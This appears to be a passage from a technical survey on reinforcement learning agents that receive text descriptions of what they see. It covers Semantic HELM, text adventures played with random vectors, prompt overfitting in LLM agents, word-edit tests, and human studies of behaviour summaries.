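Descriptions can also serve as an agent's memory. In *Semantic HELM*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2023) built an agent that stores each past image as one or more words. CLIP, an image-text matching model, compares the image with every word in a vocabulary and picks the closest matches. A frozen language model then condenses the sequence of words into a vector for the policy. The policy also receives the current image through a small convolutional network, which learns from rewards with PPO.

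The agent's memory is therefore limited to text, but its current view is not. A detail from an earlier image can influence the policy through memory only if it affected the stored words. Paischer and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with CLIP to try to make the current view readable too, but the agent performed worse. It seems to have needed visual features learned for the task.

The memory worked best in a recognition test from Psychlab, a set of simulated psychology experiments. The agent watches a stream of objects and swipes one way for objects it has seen before and the other way for new ones. An episode lasts about 2,000 steps, and the agent may have to remember up to 50 objects. After 10 million steps of training, Semantic HELM clearly outperformed the other agents, most of which did no better than always swiping in the same direction. Earlier methods needed billions of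 steps to learn this task.

In other environments, the advantage was smaller or absent. In a grid world where the agent has to remember an object and find its match at the end of a corridor, Semantic HELM did about as well as Dreamer v3 and learned faster. In Avalon, a 3D survival game, Semantic HELM scored 0.155 on a scale relative to human performance, compared with 0.146 for an agent without memory and 0.168 for Dreamer v2. The difference between Semantic HELM and the agent without memory was not significant, and the latter's score suggests that Avalon hardly requires memory.

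Reading the stored words exposed several mistakes. When a bee attacked the agent in Avalon, CLIP matched its feelers to "sword", and once the bee was dead, to "crab". In the recognition test, CLIP sometimes gave two different objects the same word, such as "icon" or "tuber". This aliasing matters a great deal in a task that requires telling objects apart. Paischer and colleagues suspected that the images were too small, and when they tried larger ones, CLIP gave the objects different words. This fault would have been much harder to find in an ordinary memory made of numbers.

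But a wrong word does not always hurt the agent's performance. In the grid world, CLIP mostly stored a ball as "miner" and a key as "narrow". The agent learned the task anyway, because it only needed different words for the two objects. Someone reading this memory could tell that CLIP had misidentified the ball, but would be wrong to expect the agent to fail.

### Playing well without the meaning of words

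If a description can call a ball a "miner", the agent may not need the words to mean anything. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested this in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* with 12 text adventure games, including Zork I. In these games, the player reads a passage, such as a description of a living room, and chooses a command, such as "move rug". The agent learned by trial and error to estimate the value of each permitted command.

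In one version, Yao and colleagues replaced every passage and command with a fixed random vector. The same text always produced the same vector, but changing a single word produced an unrelated one. The agent could recognise a passage it had received before, but had no way to tell what it meant or which other passages resembled it. The scores are percentages of the maximum, averaged over the games:

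| Input | Score at the end of training | Best score found in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary text | 21 | 38 |
| name of the location only | 12 | 35 |
| random vectors | 25 | 39 |
| ordinary text, with an extra training task | 23 | 40 |

The agent did slightly better without meaningful text. Compared with the ordinary agent, it scored lower on only one game, Zork I, and nearly twice as high on another. Reducing each passage to the location's name hurt performance substantially, because different situations in the same room looked alike. These agents mainly used the text to tell situations apart.

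An agent that attacks after receiving "a troll blocks the way" may have learned only that attacking earned points after that exact passage, though a person would naturally assume that it recognised the troll as a threat. The text-based FrozenLake agent could also have succeeded by learning which action earned points after each exact passage.

Memorising works because the agent plays the same game repeatedly. The main experiments also fixed the game's random events, although the ordinary and random-vector agents still performed similarly when these varied. The text's meaning became more useful in a new game. Yao and colleagues kept what agents had learned about text in Zork I and retrained the rest of the network on Zork III. The agent in the last row of the table, which had also learned to identify the command that led from one passage to the next, scored about 1 point out of 7. The random-vector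 agent scored about 0.3, and the ordinary text agent scored even lower.

These agents learned to process text from scratch, whereas an agent such as VIPER, whose policy is a pretrained language model, starts with a great deal of knowledge about words. A high score on familiar tasks does not show whether it still uses that knowledge after training.

### The same facts in different words

In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) tested pretrained language models by changing how they presented information to them. The models acted as agents that had to find objects in a grid world or tidy a simulated home, and the environment gave them all their information as text. Aissi later led the VIPER study.

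The researchers wrote each situation in four formats. The first listed the permitted actions, goal, observation and inventory on separate lines. The second changed the order, the third put each part between tags, and the fourth was ordinary prose. They trained agents with PPO on the first format only, then tested them on all four. These are the success rates of the two largest models on the tidying task:

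| Model | Training format | New order | Tags | Prose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion weights | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Some smaller models lost more than 30 per cent. In one run with the tagged format, an agent switched back and forth between two actions four times before it made progress. Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting.

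The models' internal vectors suggest why this happens. In the smallest model, which has 78 million weights, the vectors for two situations written in the same format had an average similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The vectors for the same situation written in two formats had a similarity of only 0.38. The vectors therefore reflected the layout of the text more than the situation it described. Integrated gradients, the attribution method VIPER uses, also highlighted different parts of the prompt in different formats, so an explanation of which words mattered in one format may be wrong for another.

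Training on all four formats made the results more even, but Aissi and colleagues found a better remedy. They kept PPO on the first format and added a penalty that pulls together the vectors for the same situation in different formats. Let D(same) be the squared distance between two such vectors, and D(different) the squared distance between vectors for two different situations. The penalty is

max( 0, D(same) − D(different) + 1 ).

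The penalty is zero once the different situations are at least 1 further apart than the matching ones. If D(same) is 3 and D(different) is 2, the penalty is 2, so training moves the matching vectors closer together or the others further apart.

The researchers then tested the agents on a fifth format that neither method had used in training. The smallest model succeeded 92 per cent of the time with the penalty, compared with 77 per cent after PPO on all four formats. Success rose from 80 to 86 per cent for one larger model and from 66 to 76 per cent for another. But the penalty didn't always help. In the grid world, the model with 780 million weights averaged 82 per cent across the four original formats with the penalty and 85 per cent without it.

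Turning images into text is supposed to protect the policy from changes in appearance, but it adds a kind of distribution shift that agents learning from pixels don't face, in which the wording changes while the world stays the same. Replacing the VLM with a newer version or editing the prompt could cause this shift, as could a new background that leads the VLM to phrase things differently.

The test formats changed the layout of the whole prompt, which is a bigger change than most rewordings of a caption. A frozen VLM with a fixed prompt would normally keep its general style, and a sentence embedding model should place paraphrases close together. Ordinary variation in captions could therefore cause a much smaller loss. Researchers could measure this loss by having a VLM describe the same test images several times in different words.

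### Changing one word

An edit test can show which words affect an action. The researcher saves everything the policy received at one step, changes one word of the description, and runs the policy again with the same history, goal and permitted commands. Recording the probability of each action is better than recording only the chosen action, because the probabilities can change a lot without changing the choice.

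Each test also needs a comparison in which the wording changes and the meaning does not. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this design to test models that score how well a caption fits an image. It pairs harmless rewordings, such as adding "a photo of", with captions in which one word has become false. For an agent in Doom, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

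| Description | Probability of turning left |
| --- | --- |
| a monster close on your left | 0.90 |
| a monster nearby on your left | 0.88 |
| a monster close on your right | 0.10 |

This agent responds to the direction, and the paraphrase barely affects its decision. If "nearby" had also reduced the probability to 0.10, the agent would be reacting to the wording, and its sensible behaviour in training would be weak evidence of how it handles new descriptions.

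Edits can mislead when the same fact appears twice. Deleting "egg" from one of VIPER's descriptions might not change the agent's action, because the list of permitted commands may still include taking the egg. A test should remove the two mentions separately and then together. An edit can also create a description that could never occur in the game, and the agent's response to it may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

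Cagliyan and colleagues ran a similar test on their image classifier, using phrases instead of single words. They took images from the 20 classes it most often got wrong and added to each caption one phrase typical of the correct class. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points on three sets of images. This shows that the phrases push the classifier toward the class they describe, but the method can't be used to improve the classifier because choosing the phrase requires knowing the answer.

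*Prism: Policy Reuse via Interpretable Strategy Mapping* (2026), unrelated to Aissi's household-task system of the same name, applies the idea to an agent that plays Go. The agent assigns each position to one of a set of learned concepts and chooses its move based on that concept. The researchers replaced the assigned concept with five others in each of 500 positions and counted how often the move changed. They also tested each concept's importance by making the agent play randomly whenever it came up. This reduced the win rate from 100 to 52 per cent for one concept, which covered 15 per cent of positions, but by less than 5 points for 60 others. A concept can therefore appear in an explanation without having much effect on whether the agent wins.

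Changing the text can also show that a convincing label is wrong. Some driving agents learn with a safety score from CLIP, which measures whether the camera image is closer to captions about safe driving or to captions about danger. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied such a score in a simulated racing game, using agents that never received it. The score fell about 20 steps before a collision, so CLIP appeared to detect the danger.

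But the score fell much more when obstacles were far away than when they were near. Tetteh and Fleming then rewrote the captions and scored the same images again. Negating all four safe captions made almost no difference, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect. CLIP mainly measured how much the image resembled a car on a racetrack, which all the original captions described. The score fell when the car began to leave the track, whether or not an obstacle was in view.

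In a separate driving test, replacing the changing score with a constant made no detectable difference to the rate of serious failures, so good driving did not show that the score detected hazards. A written description is easier to check than a similarity score because it contains claims, such as "there is a barrier ahead", that are either true or false of the image.

Changing a word in a description can show that the word affects an agent's decision, but not why. Two agents might both stop heating an egg when "cupboard" replaces "microwave" in the description. One could have learned what microwaves do, while the other memorised which commands earned rewards after which texts. Testing both with an unfamiliar appliance might distinguish them, but it would give evidence of how they generalise without revealing their reasoning.

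### Do people predict the agent better?

A readable input is useful as an explanation only if it helps people understand what the agent will do. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept bottlenecks, notes that such methods promise interpretability but "rarely test this in human studies".

The closest study is *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), which tested written summaries of an agent's behaviour. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a grid world. A program described what happened in 50 episodes, and GPT-4 used these descriptions to summarise patterns in the agent's behaviour, such as a tendency to turn towards the nearest key or door. The study compared the summaries with videos of important moments, using 192 participants.

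About 76 per cent of participants found the text better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, and participants rated it higher for clarity, usefulness and accuracy. But when they had to pick out the agent from three short videos, those who had read a summary did not do significantly better than those who had watched a video, for any of the three agents tested. For one agent, readers were still significantly more confident in their answers.

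Some participants also thought that the summaries explained the agent's reasons. One wrote that the agent sometimes turned unexpectedly and that "the summary explains why". But GPT-4 was given only records of what the agent observed and did, not the policy itself, so its explanation was a guess from behaviour that a person could also have made. Experts judged most of the points in the summaries correct, but none accepted one summary's claim that the agent frequently checked for walls.

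Unlike the text in the earlier cases, the summaries that Admoni and colleagues tested covered many episodes instead of a single decision, and the agents did not act on them. In a direct test, some people would see only the image, others would also see the description that the policy received, and both groups would predict the next action.

Such a study should include many steps where the description is wrong or incomplete, because an accurate description may add little to what people can already see in the image. If the description leaves out an egg, readers may be able to predict that the agent will keep searching. They could still be wrong, since VIPER's agent took the apple instead.
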